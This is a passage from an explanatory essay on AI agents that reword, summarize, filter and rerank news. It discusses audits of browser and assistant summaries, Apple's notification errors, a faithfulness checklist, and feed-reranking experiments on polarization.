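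Choosing news from one's own side may not make people more hostile. Donghee Jo's "Better the Devil You Know" reports that letting people choose like-minded news reduced polarization in an experiment with a South Korean news app, registered as *Selective Exposure and Political Polarization* (2019). One possible reason is that readers know how their usual sources lean and allow for it. They have no such experience with a slant that software produces on demand.

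Whether the slider serves readers depends on why they want it. Some people pick their own side's news because they enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed, and others because they think it is more accurate. An earlier experiment by Chopra, Haaland and Roth, which Capozza and colleagues summarize, suggests that the two motives matter about equally to readers. A reader who wants accuracy gets nothing from the slider, because the model has no information about the event beyond the summary it is rewording and can only add slant.

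Rewording an article can change what a person appears to have said, which no reader is requesting by asking for a liberal perspective. The liberal version of the DOGE story reports that Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, raised alarms about "reckless cuts" to food aid. In the Regular version, Moran is worried about the food aid, but the word "reckless" doesn't appear. A reader of the liberal version could easily come away believing that a Republican senator had called Trump's cuts reckless, and might repeat it in an argument.

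Many people who use a partisan slider might also be content with another option. Readers who were offered Facts Only spent 46% of their time on it. That is close to the 25% that others spent on Liberal and Conservative combined, plus the 19 points by which Regular's share fell. Capozza and colleagues take the popularity of Facts Only as a sign that many people choose partisan news because they trust it more. Two of these four researchers also worked on TailorMadeTimes, so this is not an independent opinion. No participant could choose between Facts Only and a partisan version, so nobody knows how many partisans would pick Facts Only over their own side's version.

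An agent can reasonably offer a partisan setting, but only to readers who ask for it, and with a less opinionated version beside it. It should never turn the setting on because of what a reader clicks. As with any one-sided digest, it should attribute each opinion to whoever holds it. TailorMadeTimes mostly changed adjectives, which gave readers neither their party's real arguments nor a reliable account of what the senators said.

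## Summarizing news without distorting it

TailorMadeTimes users chose a tone or a slant with sliders, but a reader who clicks "Summarize" usually expects the same news in less time. A summary can still change what that reader learns, even if every sentence in it is true.

### How true statements can mislead

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) includes a Belgian example of a missing qualification. ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analyzed in 2024. According to the source it cited, only 29 of those events had enough data to judge, and climate change had intensified 25 of the 29. Both numbers in ChatGPT's answer are correct, but they suggest a share of 11%, when the share among events with enough data was 86%.

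Summaries can also easily lose attribution, because saying who made a claim takes up words. When Czech Radio asked Microsoft's Copilot what NATO does, the answer stated as fact that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", though the source was an interview with a politician. Copilot also stated as fact the White House's account of how it had calculated its tariffs, though several economists had refuted that account.

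A model can also mislead readers by adding background that the article lacks. If a summary of an article about a mayor's new park adds that prosecutors investigated the mayor in 2019, readers will suspect the park deal, although the reporter never connected the two. Softer wording can mislead too, such as changing "rammed" to "struck" in a report on the truck near the White House.

### Checking 41,331 browser summaries

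Until 2026 nobody had tested the summary functions of web browsers on a large scale. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, using political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, center and right. In February and March 2026, their program opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet, requested a summary the way an ordinary user would, and saved the result. They analyzed 41,331 summaries, covering the 13,777 articles that all three browsers had summarized.

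The scoring had two steps:

1. GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences that a reader could understand on their own.
2. It compared each sentence with the article. A sentence counted as supported only if the article backed every fact in it. It counted as contradicted if the article conflicted with any fact in it, and otherwise as unverifiable.

People checked 880 of these labels and agreed with 94% of them.

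| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% | 26.5% |

Edge had the highest share of accurate sentences, but Comet had the highest share of summaries without errors. That can happen if Comet's summaries are shorter or if its errors are concentrated in fewer summaries. Accuracy hardly depended on the outlet's politics, and it varied by only five points between the best topic (courts) and the worst (guns).

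A summary sentence that fails verification may still be true. In a sample of 90 summaries, a researcher examined the 163 sentences that had failed. Of these, 38 were mostly harmless additions of accurate background or details from elsewhere on the page, such as a video's title. Another 51 attributed something to the wrong person or group, often by merging two speakers, so that "A said X and B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y". In 37, the summary stated outright what the article had only implied, or went beyond it. A further 27 were worded inaccurately, including one that said Trump had made no attempts to make peace with Nikki Haley, when the article said he had made "few attempts". One sentence marked as a contradiction had corrected a mistake in the article.

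The remaining nine sentences were made up. One gave "security concerns" as Trump's reason for not naming the cities where immigration raids would take place, though the article gave no reason. Xia and colleagues emphasize that such inventions account for less than 1% of all sentences, but each of the nine was in a different summary, so one summary in ten contained one. With a sample this small, the true share of summaries could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

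The audit probably overstates the browsers' accuracy for two reasons. First, it checked whether the facts in a summary were in the article, but didn't check whether the summary left out any of the article's main facts. (The fact check of TailorMadeTimes did both.) A summary could therefore score 100% even if it omitted the evacuation order from a wildfire report. Second, the researchers discarded summaries of pages blocked by a CAPTCHA, a test to keep out bots. Chrome sometimes produced a plausible summary of such a page anyway, and they removed 628 of its summaries for this reason, compared with seven each from Edge and Comet. Human readers see fewer CAPTCHAs than an automated program does, but a reader who got such a summary might not realize that the browser hadn't had access to the article.

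### What a 2.5% error rate means for one summary

People read whole summaries, so the error rate per sentence understates how often they will encounter an error. If each sentence has a probability *p* of contradicting the article, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one contradiction in *n* sentences is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 0.025 and ten sentences, about the average length in the hand-checked sample, the result is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Edge's rate would give 17%, and Chrome's 29%.

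Errors probably aren't independent, because a complicated article gives a model several chances to go wrong. If they cluster, fewer summaries contain errors, but those that do have more of them on average. The hand-checked sample had 19 contradicted sentences in 90 summaries, so at most 21% of those summaries had one, and the figure of 22% is probably a little high. Clustering doesn't change the total number of errors. Someone who reads five ten-sentence summaries a day would see about nine contradicted sentences a week. Many would be trivial, such as a plural where the article had a singular, but the reader wouldn't know which ones mattered.

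### Less anger and sometimes more fear

Xia and colleagues also had software rate the tone of every article and summary. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56% had summaries that were less angry. Edge softened anger most often (73%), followed by Chrome (53%) and Comet (42%). The browsers added anger to the summaries of only 2% of articles that had none.

Fear changed less consistently. The browsers reduced it in 21% of fearful articles and added it to 12% of calm ones. One cause of the added fear was compression, which removed the hedges and context that had made a story less alarming. For example, summaries of a detailed article about a contested Democratic primary used words like "flashpoint". Another article began by reporting that firefighters had a fire under control and then described how it started. The summaries put the outbreak first, which is a natural order but gives readers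 the danger before the reassurance.

The percentages are approximate. When a person rated 25 articles and their 75 summaries, the software's ratings matched the person's in 80% of cases for anger and 74% for fear. But rating errors alone could hardly explain why anger fell so much more often than it rose.

### Did the browsers favor a party?

The browsers softened articles favorable to Republicans much more often than articles critical of them. The table shows how often a summary was more neutral toward a party than its article.

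| Browser | Favorable to Republicans | Critical of Republicans | Favorable to Democrats | Critical of Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 53% | 24% | 37% | 37% |
| Chrome | 40% | 24% | 38% | 33% |
| Comet | 31% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Average | 41% | 23% | 35% | 33% |

Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries and concluded that the difference may come partly from how journalists write. Praise often depends on upbeat framing or one-sided quotations, which summarizing tends to remove. Criticism is more often the substance of the article, so a summary of a report that a senator broke a promise has to mention the broken promise. The researchers also noticed that criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in articles that praised Republicans, and side themes are easy to cut. In the full set, 27% of articles critical of Democrats also favored Republicans, while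 14% of those critical of Republicans also favored Democrats.

This explanation fits Chrome and Comet fairly well. Both softened praise of the two parties about equally often, and both softened criticism of Democrats more, as one would expect if that criticism was often a side theme. But it doesn't fit Edge. All three browsers summarized the same articles, so the journalists' wording can't explain why Edge softened praise of Republicans more often than Chrome did (53% against 40%) when the two treated praise of Democrats almost identically. Edge also introduced its summary as "neutral" instead of "concise" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles but only 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may be biased.

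Even for the other two browsers, an explanation based on 20 articles is only a hypothesis. A better test would be to swap the parties and the politicians' names in an article and compare the summaries of the two versions. Any consistent difference in softening would then come from the software, although models might also react to how implausible some of the swapped stories were.

The tilt had little effect on the overall balance of coverage. Articles critical of Republicans outnumbered favorable ones by five to one, so the browsers removed more criticism of Republicans than praise, even though they softened a smaller share of the criticism. Republicans' net score (the share of favorable articles minus the share of critical ones) was 14 percentage points below Democrats' in the original articles. In the summaries, it was 15 points below in Edge, 14 in Comet and 13 in Chrome. A person who mostly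 reads pro-Republican articles in Edge would see a much larger change than these averages suggest. The browsers consistently declined to summarize pages from Breitbart, a right-wing news site, and ZeroHedge, a financial blog, so the researchers left both sites out.

### When softening is a fault

Many readers may welcome calmer summaries. Xia and colleagues point out that negative news lowers people's well-being and leads some to avoid the news altogether. But these readers had asked only for a shorter text. The audit can't show whether the softening comes from the companies' instructions or from how language models write. Deliberate softening for users' own good would be paternalism, but companies should tell users about it even if it is only a side effect.

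Softening a story's tone is a fault when the tone conveys information readers need. Suppose a county warns that nitrates have contaminated the tap water and that parents must not give it to babies, even after boiling it. A summary that mentions "an advisory about water quality" is accurate, but a parent who read it might keep mixing formula with tap water. The audit would count that sentence as supported and might record the loss of fear as an improvement.

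How a summary should handle emotion also depends on whose it is. If families shouted at officials during a hearing about a collapsed bridge, the summary should report their anger because it is part of what happened. If a columnist is angry, the summary can attribute the anger to the columnist. Cutting a reporter's own adjectives usually does less harm. The audit measured the anger expressed in an article but didn't separate these cases, so some of the softening in that 56% was probably harmless and some wasn't.

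As with headlines, softening an article's language can also remove a warning sign of bias. A summary that replaces a partisan article's heated words but keeps its one-sided selection of facts may seem more impartial than the article.

### Why journalists found more errors in AI assistants

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), conducted with the BBC, gives a much worse impression of AI and news. For the study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, including "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing, and whether they separated opinion from fact.

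They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three.

The assistants had a harder task than the browsers because they had to find articles, decide which were current, and combine them. In May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. A browser that summarizes an article about Leo is much less likely to make that mistake. The assistants also did worse when facts kept changing. 47% of answers about the earthquake's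 death toll had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

| | Browser audit | EBU and BBC study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarize the open article | Answer a question about the news |
| Unit | One sentence | One whole answer |
| Compared with | That article | The facts and the cited sources |
| Judge | GPT-5.5, with human checks | Journalists |
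| Omissions | Not counted | Counted under "context" |
| Main result | 17.2% of sentences not fully supported | 45% of answers with a significant issue |

The two studies' findings are closer than their main results suggest. About 73% of the browser summaries had at least one sentence that the article didn't fully support, and 81% of the assistants' answers had some kind of issue. An estimated 22% of ten-sentence summaries contradict their article, and 20% of the assistants' answers had significant accuracy problems.

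That similarity is partly a coincidence. The journalists reserved "significant" for problems that could materially mislead someone, whereas the audit counted even trivial contradictions. The journalists also worked for the broadcasters whose reports the assistants were supposed to use, so they knew the material well but had an interest in how the assistants treated it. A summary of an open article is probably more reliable than an assistant's answer to a news question, though not by as much as the figures of 82.8% and 45% suggest.

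The 2025 results are also out of date. In a comparison limited to the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% to 37% between two rounds about six months apart. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still relying on the 2025 figures in July 2026.

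A smaller test in August 2026 had a more encouraging result, but for a different task. The American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard wrote questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The article reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. There were 30 questions, for six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. A chatbot that can reject a false premise may still leave out the qualifications in a true story.

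### Apple's notification summaries

A news alert may give a model only a dozen words to work from, far fewer than an article. In late 2024, Apple's software began grouping iPhone alerts and summarizing each group. That December, a summary under the BBC's name falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* lists two more false alerts. Before the final of the world darts championship had taken place, one announced that Luke Littler had won the title. The other stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

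Willison (2024) describes a similar error in Apple's summary of a New York Times alert. The alert was about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, and Apple's version was "Netanyahu arrested". Dropping the word "warrant" turned a court order into an arrest that hadn't happened. Willison understood that the model ran on the phone itself and had about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small for a language model. Running on the phone is good for privacy, but small models make more mistakes.

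The alerts seemed to come from the news organizations' own apps, so the publishers risked being blamed for them. In BBC research that accompanied the EBU study, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

After the BBC complained, Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps in January 2025. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes Apple promising to improve them in a later update. The summaries continued for other apps, but Apple put them in italics, labeled the feature a beta, warned about mistakes, and let people turn it off from the lock screen, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*.

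Apple brought news summaries back with iOS 26 in September 2025. Users now choose whether to include news apps, and Apple warns them that summarizing may change a headline's meaning. Asking first is an improvement, because readers who accept the risk have at least been told about it. But a warning they see once, during setup, doesn't help them tell which later summaries are wrong.

A news alert is already a summary, usually one that an editor has written or approved. If five alerts don't fit on the screen, the phone could show the latest in full and a count of the others, which would save almost as much space without rewriting anything.

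### A checklist for a faithful summary

Suppose an article reports that a county health officer said on Tuesday that lead from a closed smelter may have reached two wells. The smelter's owner disputes this. Test results are due on Friday, and the officer has urged families not to drink from the wells until then.

A careless summary might be "Lead from a closed smelter has reached two wells, and residents may want to consider other water sources this week." A faithful one is about twice as long: "The county health officer said on March 3 that lead from a closed smelter may have reached two wells, which the smelter's owner disputes. The officer urged families not to drink from them before test results arrive on March 6."

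Before showing a summary, an agent should check the following:

1. **Attribution.** Each disputed claim or opinion still has its speaker, and the summary hasn't merged two speakers into one. Quotations match the article word for word. In the EBU and BBC study, 12% of the answers with direct quotations had significant problems with them. If the model adds background, it appears on a separate line with a label.
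2. **Dates.** The summary gives the article's date and replaces "Tuesday" or "yesterday" with a calendar date, since someone may read it a week later. One Copilot answer in 2025 reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was "underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006.
3. **Uncertainty.** Words such as "may" and "alleged" are still there, and so are the denominators of any fractions. If the article reports that nobody knows the cause of a fire, the summary should include that instead of filling the gap with a likely explanation.
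4. **Omissions.** The agent checks for missing core facts as well as unsupported ones, and safety instructions stay in however short the summary has to be.
5. **A link to the original.** Ideally each sentence links to the passage it came from, so that checking takes seconds. But according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Most readers will probably never see the original, so the summary has to be accurate without it.
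6. **A stated tone policy.** The reader can see in a few words what the agent does to tone. "Keeps the article's tone" is the best default for people who have asked only for brevity. "Calmer wording" should be a setting that readers choose, and it should leave official warnings and quoted anger alone. The developer should test either policy on articles about both parties and publish how often the agent softens each.

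## Filtering and reordering a feed

An agent that filters a feed, the stream of posts on a social network or news app, can keep the reader from ever learning that a story exists, which even a poor summary would reveal. Moving a post down often has the same effect, because people stop scrolling long before they run out of posts.

### How an extension changes a feed

A social network's web page requests posts from the company's servers in batches, and a browser extension can alter a batch before the page displays it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe an extension that worked on Facebook, X and Reddit:

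1. When someone opened one of the sites, the extension requested the first batch of posts, usually about 50.
2. It sent their text to the researchers' server, along with any written descriptions of pictures.
3. A program there scored the posts. Depending on the version, it then reordered them, removed some or added others.
4. The page displayed the new list as if the network had sent it. Ads and posts without text kept their places.

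The server had half a second for this, so the researchers used small, fast models on the posts already in the feed and had larger OpenAI models rate possible additions in advance. *Alexandria*, which reorders X by values that the user picks, has a language model score every post while the user waits, which takes five to ten seconds. The model gives each post a 0, 1 or 2 for how strongly it expresses each chosen value. The extension multiplies each rating by the weight the user has given that value, between −1 and 1, and adds up the results.

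An extension can reorder only the posts it receives, which the network has already chosen to hold the user's attention. If X never sends a post about a flood in the user's town, no scoring rule can move it to the top. An agent with its own source of posts could add one.

Suppose a batch contains five posts. One rule that Stray and colleagues tested averages six scores, each between 0 and 1, for reasoning, personal stories, compassion, respect, curiosity and affinity (a sense of shared interests). Another rule starts with the same average, *B*, and subtracts half of two others:

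$$\text{score} = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

*P* measures divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage. *T* measures toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. The posts and values below are hypothetical.

| Post | B | P | T | Place by B alone | Full score | Place by full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse describes a night on an understaffed ward and calls the hospital's owners "heartless liars" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.05 | 3 |
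| A voter asks the other party's supporters what they think of a school tax | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| A long argument, with figures, that the other party's voters endanger children | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.00 | 4 |
| The county clerk announces the election date and polling hours | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.10 | 2 |
| "Anyone who voted for this is an idiot" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 5 | −0.55 | 5 |

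Someone who reads only the top two posts would see the nurse's complaint under the first rule but not the second, though both rules sound reasonable. The clerk's notice comes fourth under the first rule because it contains no compassion, curiosity or personal story. Neither score depends on whether a post is true or whether the reader needs the information.

### Five rankers and who designed them

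Stray and colleagues used their extension to compare five ranking programs, or rankers, from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the American presidential election. They recruited mostly through market research firms, which gave a screening survey to more than 250,000 people. 9,386 people kept the extension for at least a week. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one ranker or to a control group that saw the networks' usual order.

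The research team chose the first two rankers in the table. Both use classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for that part of the study. The other three came from a competition judged by academics. The last column gives the change in an index of polarization, in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change (p < 0.05).

| Ranker | What counted as good, and what the ranker did | Who set the standard | Polarization |
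|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Constructive posts and comments, by the first rule above; moved them up | Jigsaw, whose classifiers learned from people's ratings of online comments | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | The same, minus divisive and toxic language, by the second rule | Jigsaw | −0.042* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Posts that defy party stereotypes, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for Black Americans; replaced the most political fifth of the feed | Siddarth Srinivasan of Harvard and eight others, using GPT-4o | −0.020 |
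| Diverse Approval | Posts on political or social issues that average Democrats and average Republicans would both find "valuable, interesting, and engaging"; replaced other posts on such issues | Luke Thorburn of King's College London and five others, using GPT-4o-mini | −0.011 |
| Add News | Posts from 95 outlets across the political spectrum that NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, two rating companies, consider reliable; added them, up to 15% of the feed | Muhammed Haroon of UC Davis and three others, including Stray | −0.044* |

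These standards contain many smaller judgments. Challenging Stereotypes, for example, used hand-set limits on how pessimistic, frivolous or outrage-provoking an added post could be, and excluded strongly partisan posts from both ends of the political spectrum. A committed socialist or nationalist would have lost some political posts and received only milder ones in their place.

"Bridging" also means different things across the rankers. It usually means favoring content that people on opposing political sides both find valuable, which is how X's Community Notes selects corrections, using ratings from real users. Diverse Approval instead uses a model's predictions of how two average partisans would react, which its designers did not systematically validate. Models predicted partisans' reactions badly in Feroz and Kunst's headline experiments, which is a reason to doubt those predictions. Jigsaw's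 classifiers measure how considerately a post is written, and a one-sided post can also score well on that.

### Less polarization, worse experiences

The researchers asked people how warmly they felt toward each party's voters, from 0 to 100 degrees, and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. They combined the answers into an index of affective polarization, or dislike of the opposing party's supporters. Across two follow-up surveys, one just before the election and one in January, the index was 0.027 standard deviations lower among people with any of the five rankers than the control group's results would predict.

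The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of roughly 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's long-term growth of about 0.6 degrees a year and conclude that the rankers undid about two and a half years of it. That is accurate, but it makes a 4% reduction sound large. The change in degrees alone was significant only at the more lenient 10% level. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, which not everyone would count as progress.

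The other main results were mixed:

- **Time.** People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Diverse Approval was the exception, cutting time on X by half a minute.
- **Experience.** An index of people's recent experiences on the three networks fell by 0.038 standard deviations. It covered whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world.
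- **News knowledge.** Scores on a quiz of true and false headlines did not change overall, even with Add News. Among participants who weren't Democrats they fell by 0.147 standard deviations, though with two dozen such subgroup comparisons this could be chance.
- **Trust and well-being.** General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not measurably change.

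The study had ten main outcomes, so one could easily have reached significance by chance. After a strict correction for this, the decline in users' experience would still be significant, but the drop in polarization would not. The evidence that the rankers made the experience slightly worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization. Among people who had not used X just before the study, polarization showed no clear change.

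Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline in experience. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts to make room for them. The researchers suggest that people may have valued some of the removed posts, that news can be depressing, and that people dislike having their assumptions contradicted. A reader who had chosen one of these rankers might accept a worse experience in exchange for a broader view of politics.

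The rankers had little opportunity to affect anyone, because participants spent an average of only eight or nine minutes a day on the three sites in their desktop browsers, and the extension couldn't change their phone apps. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform used such a ranker for all its users, partly because politicians and journalists would adjust what they post. That is plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test it.

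### The earlier experiment on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on X alone. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes how a language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile, as did about one in ten of the posts that participants normally saw.

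The 1,256 participants used X for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension didn't change their feeds for the first three days. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which reduced the number they saw by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

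People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17, but they point in opposite directions, as predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger, by about five points out of 100, and less sadness, by about four. The effect on emotions had faded by the survey after the experiment, and nobody measured how long the warmer feelings lasted.

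Stray and colleagues see their 1.5 degrees as a sign that such results may replicate. But that figure is a change in the gap between the parties, while Piccardi and colleagues report warmth toward the other party. Other experiments found no effect on polarization, including several on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and one on X, published by Gauthier and colleagues in Nature in 2026, that switched people between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Those experiments changed feeds in general ways instead of singling out hostile posts, which may explain the difference.

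### Agreeing to a study is not choosing a ranking

Participants in both studies consented to take part. The recruitment text for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge mentioned "small changes to which content you see on social media". But participants were not told which changes to expect and could not choose them. In the X experiment, 74.2% said afterward they had noticed no effect on their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users basically couldn't notice the reranking.

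This secrecy is good experimental practice, because people who know that software is meant to make them like Republicans more may answer the survey accordingly. But it means both studies tested feeds ordered by someone else's judgment, so they can't show how the same rules would affect readers who had chosen the rules themselves. Those readers might respond more, because they want the change, or less, because people who ask for a calmer feed may not be very hostile to begin with.

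The goal was also mainly social. Someone who is angry at a party for good reasons may not see feeling two degrees warmer toward that party as a benefit. A platform that adopted these rankers to protect democracy would be disloyal rather than paternalistic, because its feed would serve a purpose, however worthy, that the reader never agreed to.

Jia also emphasized that the team hadn't removed any posts, because of concerns about censorship. Users could still reach the hostile posts by scrolling far enough. But when moving posts down cuts exposure by 91%, most readers will hardly notice the difference between demotion and removal, so an agent should need the same permission for both.

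### Feeds that readers instruct in plain language

Several companies now let readers describe the feed they want. On Threads, Meta's rival to X, a user can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, and the feed adjusts for three days. The time limit is sensible, but the request shouldn't have to be public, because someone who wants fewer posts about pregnancy after a miscarriage would have to say so in front of others.

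Google's version is private and lasts longer. *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* (Loew, 2026) announced in August that people could use a menu in Discover to request, for example, videos about road trips but not camping. The feed adjusts at once and saves the request. This gives readers some of the authority that people have over an agent they appoint, although Google still decides everything they haven't mentioned.

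Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build entire feeds. Tools such as SkyFeed and Graze let users combine sources, keywords and filters, but users have to turn a wish like "thoughtful posts about climate policy" into rules themselves. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do that work. The model turns a description into a list of sources and criteria, which the user can edit, and then scores posts against them. The user also decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count. Fifteen Bluesky users tried it over several weeks. They found new material and felt more in control, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to.

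Even readers who make the effort to adjust their feed may be misunderstood. In *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), ten people compared three sets of feed controls on Bluesky. The simplest set had buttons such as "rarely show", which convey a judgment but not the reason for it. One person pressed that button on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the software inferred that they disliked art and design. Richer controls let users click on the topic or word in a post that they meant. Several people found these less tiring than simpler controls because they spent less time correcting mistakes.

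However, five of the ten participants said that curating a feed conflicted with their reasons for opening one, and one would rather "close my tab and open Reddit". Six wanted more variety or balance, but none of the controls let them request it directly, because every rule applied to one kind of post rather than to the whole feed.

*Alexandria* comes closest to a trial in which readers chose the ranking rule. In it, 257 people had ten minutes to reorder their own X feeds. A random 44 of them got the full library of 78 values, and the others got one of six smaller sets. People with the full library gave "Cheerful" the highest average weight (0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1). They gave "Care, compassion, empathy" 0.30, so their choices partly matched Jigsaw's idea of good content. But they gave "Adherence to norms" −0.30, and no ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge promoted cheerfulness.

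The study measured which values people chose but not what they later believed, knew or felt about the other party. The TailorMadeTimes trial measured effects on readers who chose their own settings, but its sliders changed the wording of stories, not which stories readers saw. A similar feed trial would let one group write its own rule, give another group a rule without asking, and compare both with people whose feeds stayed the same.

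### What a filter can hide by mistake

Readers who suspect that an agent has reworded an article can at least examine the text, but they can't examine a post it has hidden. Goyal and colleagues' software therefore requires a closer topic match to exclude a post than to include one, because users can see a wrongly included post and complain about it. Users sometimes notice a filter's mistakes when it fails completely. One participant excluded a dietary term and was left with an empty feed, but probably wouldn't have noticed if the filter had wrongly removed one post in twenty.

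Toxicity filters can remove justified anger. Jigsaw's classifier for moral outrage is meant to detect anger, disgust or frustration toward people who seem to have violated the writer's ethical standards. That description fits an internet bully, but it also fits the nurse in the example, or a father whose child drank contaminated water. People often write angrily about injustices they have suffered, so a filter that hides anger can hide their accounts while leaving a polite defense of the water company in the feed.

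Classifiers also don't always measure what their names suggest. Stray and colleagues had to drop one for "nuance" because it mostly detected long comments, and one for profanity because it flagged too many constructive posts. They found these faults by checking, but a company that sells a "less toxic" feed may not check as carefully, and its users have no way to check.

"No politics" is a harder instruction to follow than it seems. The X experiment counted any mention of officials, social issues, news or current events as political, which covered 32% of the posts participants saw. A filter using that definition would hide the county clerk's election notice and probably a governor's evacuation order. The reader most likely wanted to avoid partisan arguments and didn't mind learning when to vote.

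A narrower definition helps, but software will still misapply it. The classifier that Diverse Approval used to recognize posts on political and social issues was right 89.3% of the time when its designers tested it on posts from X. At that rate, it would misclassify about 17 of the 158 posts that the average person in the X experiment saw each day. The reader could see and report the political posts that slipped through, but not the other posts that were removed by mistake.

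### Exceptions, expiry dates and a log

An agent can prevent many of these mistakes by showing the reader how it interpreted a request before it hides anything. In Pilot, a language model turns a request into proposed rules, which take effect only after the user accepts them. For "no politics", the agent could propose to hide posts about parties, candidates and policy disputes but keep voting dates, polling places and emergency orders. The reader could then remove any of these exceptions. The agent could also show a few posts from the past day that the rule would have hidden, since people often spot a bad rule more easily from examples than from its wording.

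Many wishes are temporary. A reader may want no football scores until they have watched the match, or no politics until the election is over. Each rule should have an end date if the request suggests one, and the agent should ask now and then whether the others still apply. Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the old and conflicting rules that build up as people react quickly to single posts. One participant expected to ruin the feed this way and repair it every couple of days. Pilot keeps a history so users can restore an earlier version, but its designers have only proposed automatic expiry, not built it.

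An agent should hide only what the reader wants gone altogether. Participants in an earlier seven-person study of Pilot made this distinction themselves, using filters for what they were certain about and weights, which only move posts up or down, for milder preferences. One participant avoided filters almost entirely for fear of missing something.

For posts that the agent does hide, it should keep a log. A weekly version might look like this:

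| Rule | Posts hidden | Least certain decision | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No politics, except voting information and emergencies | 212 | A school board's vote to close a school | November 10 |
| No insults | 41 | A nurse's complaint about staffing | Ask again in January |
| No posts about gluten | 0 | None | Ask now: this rule has never matched anything |

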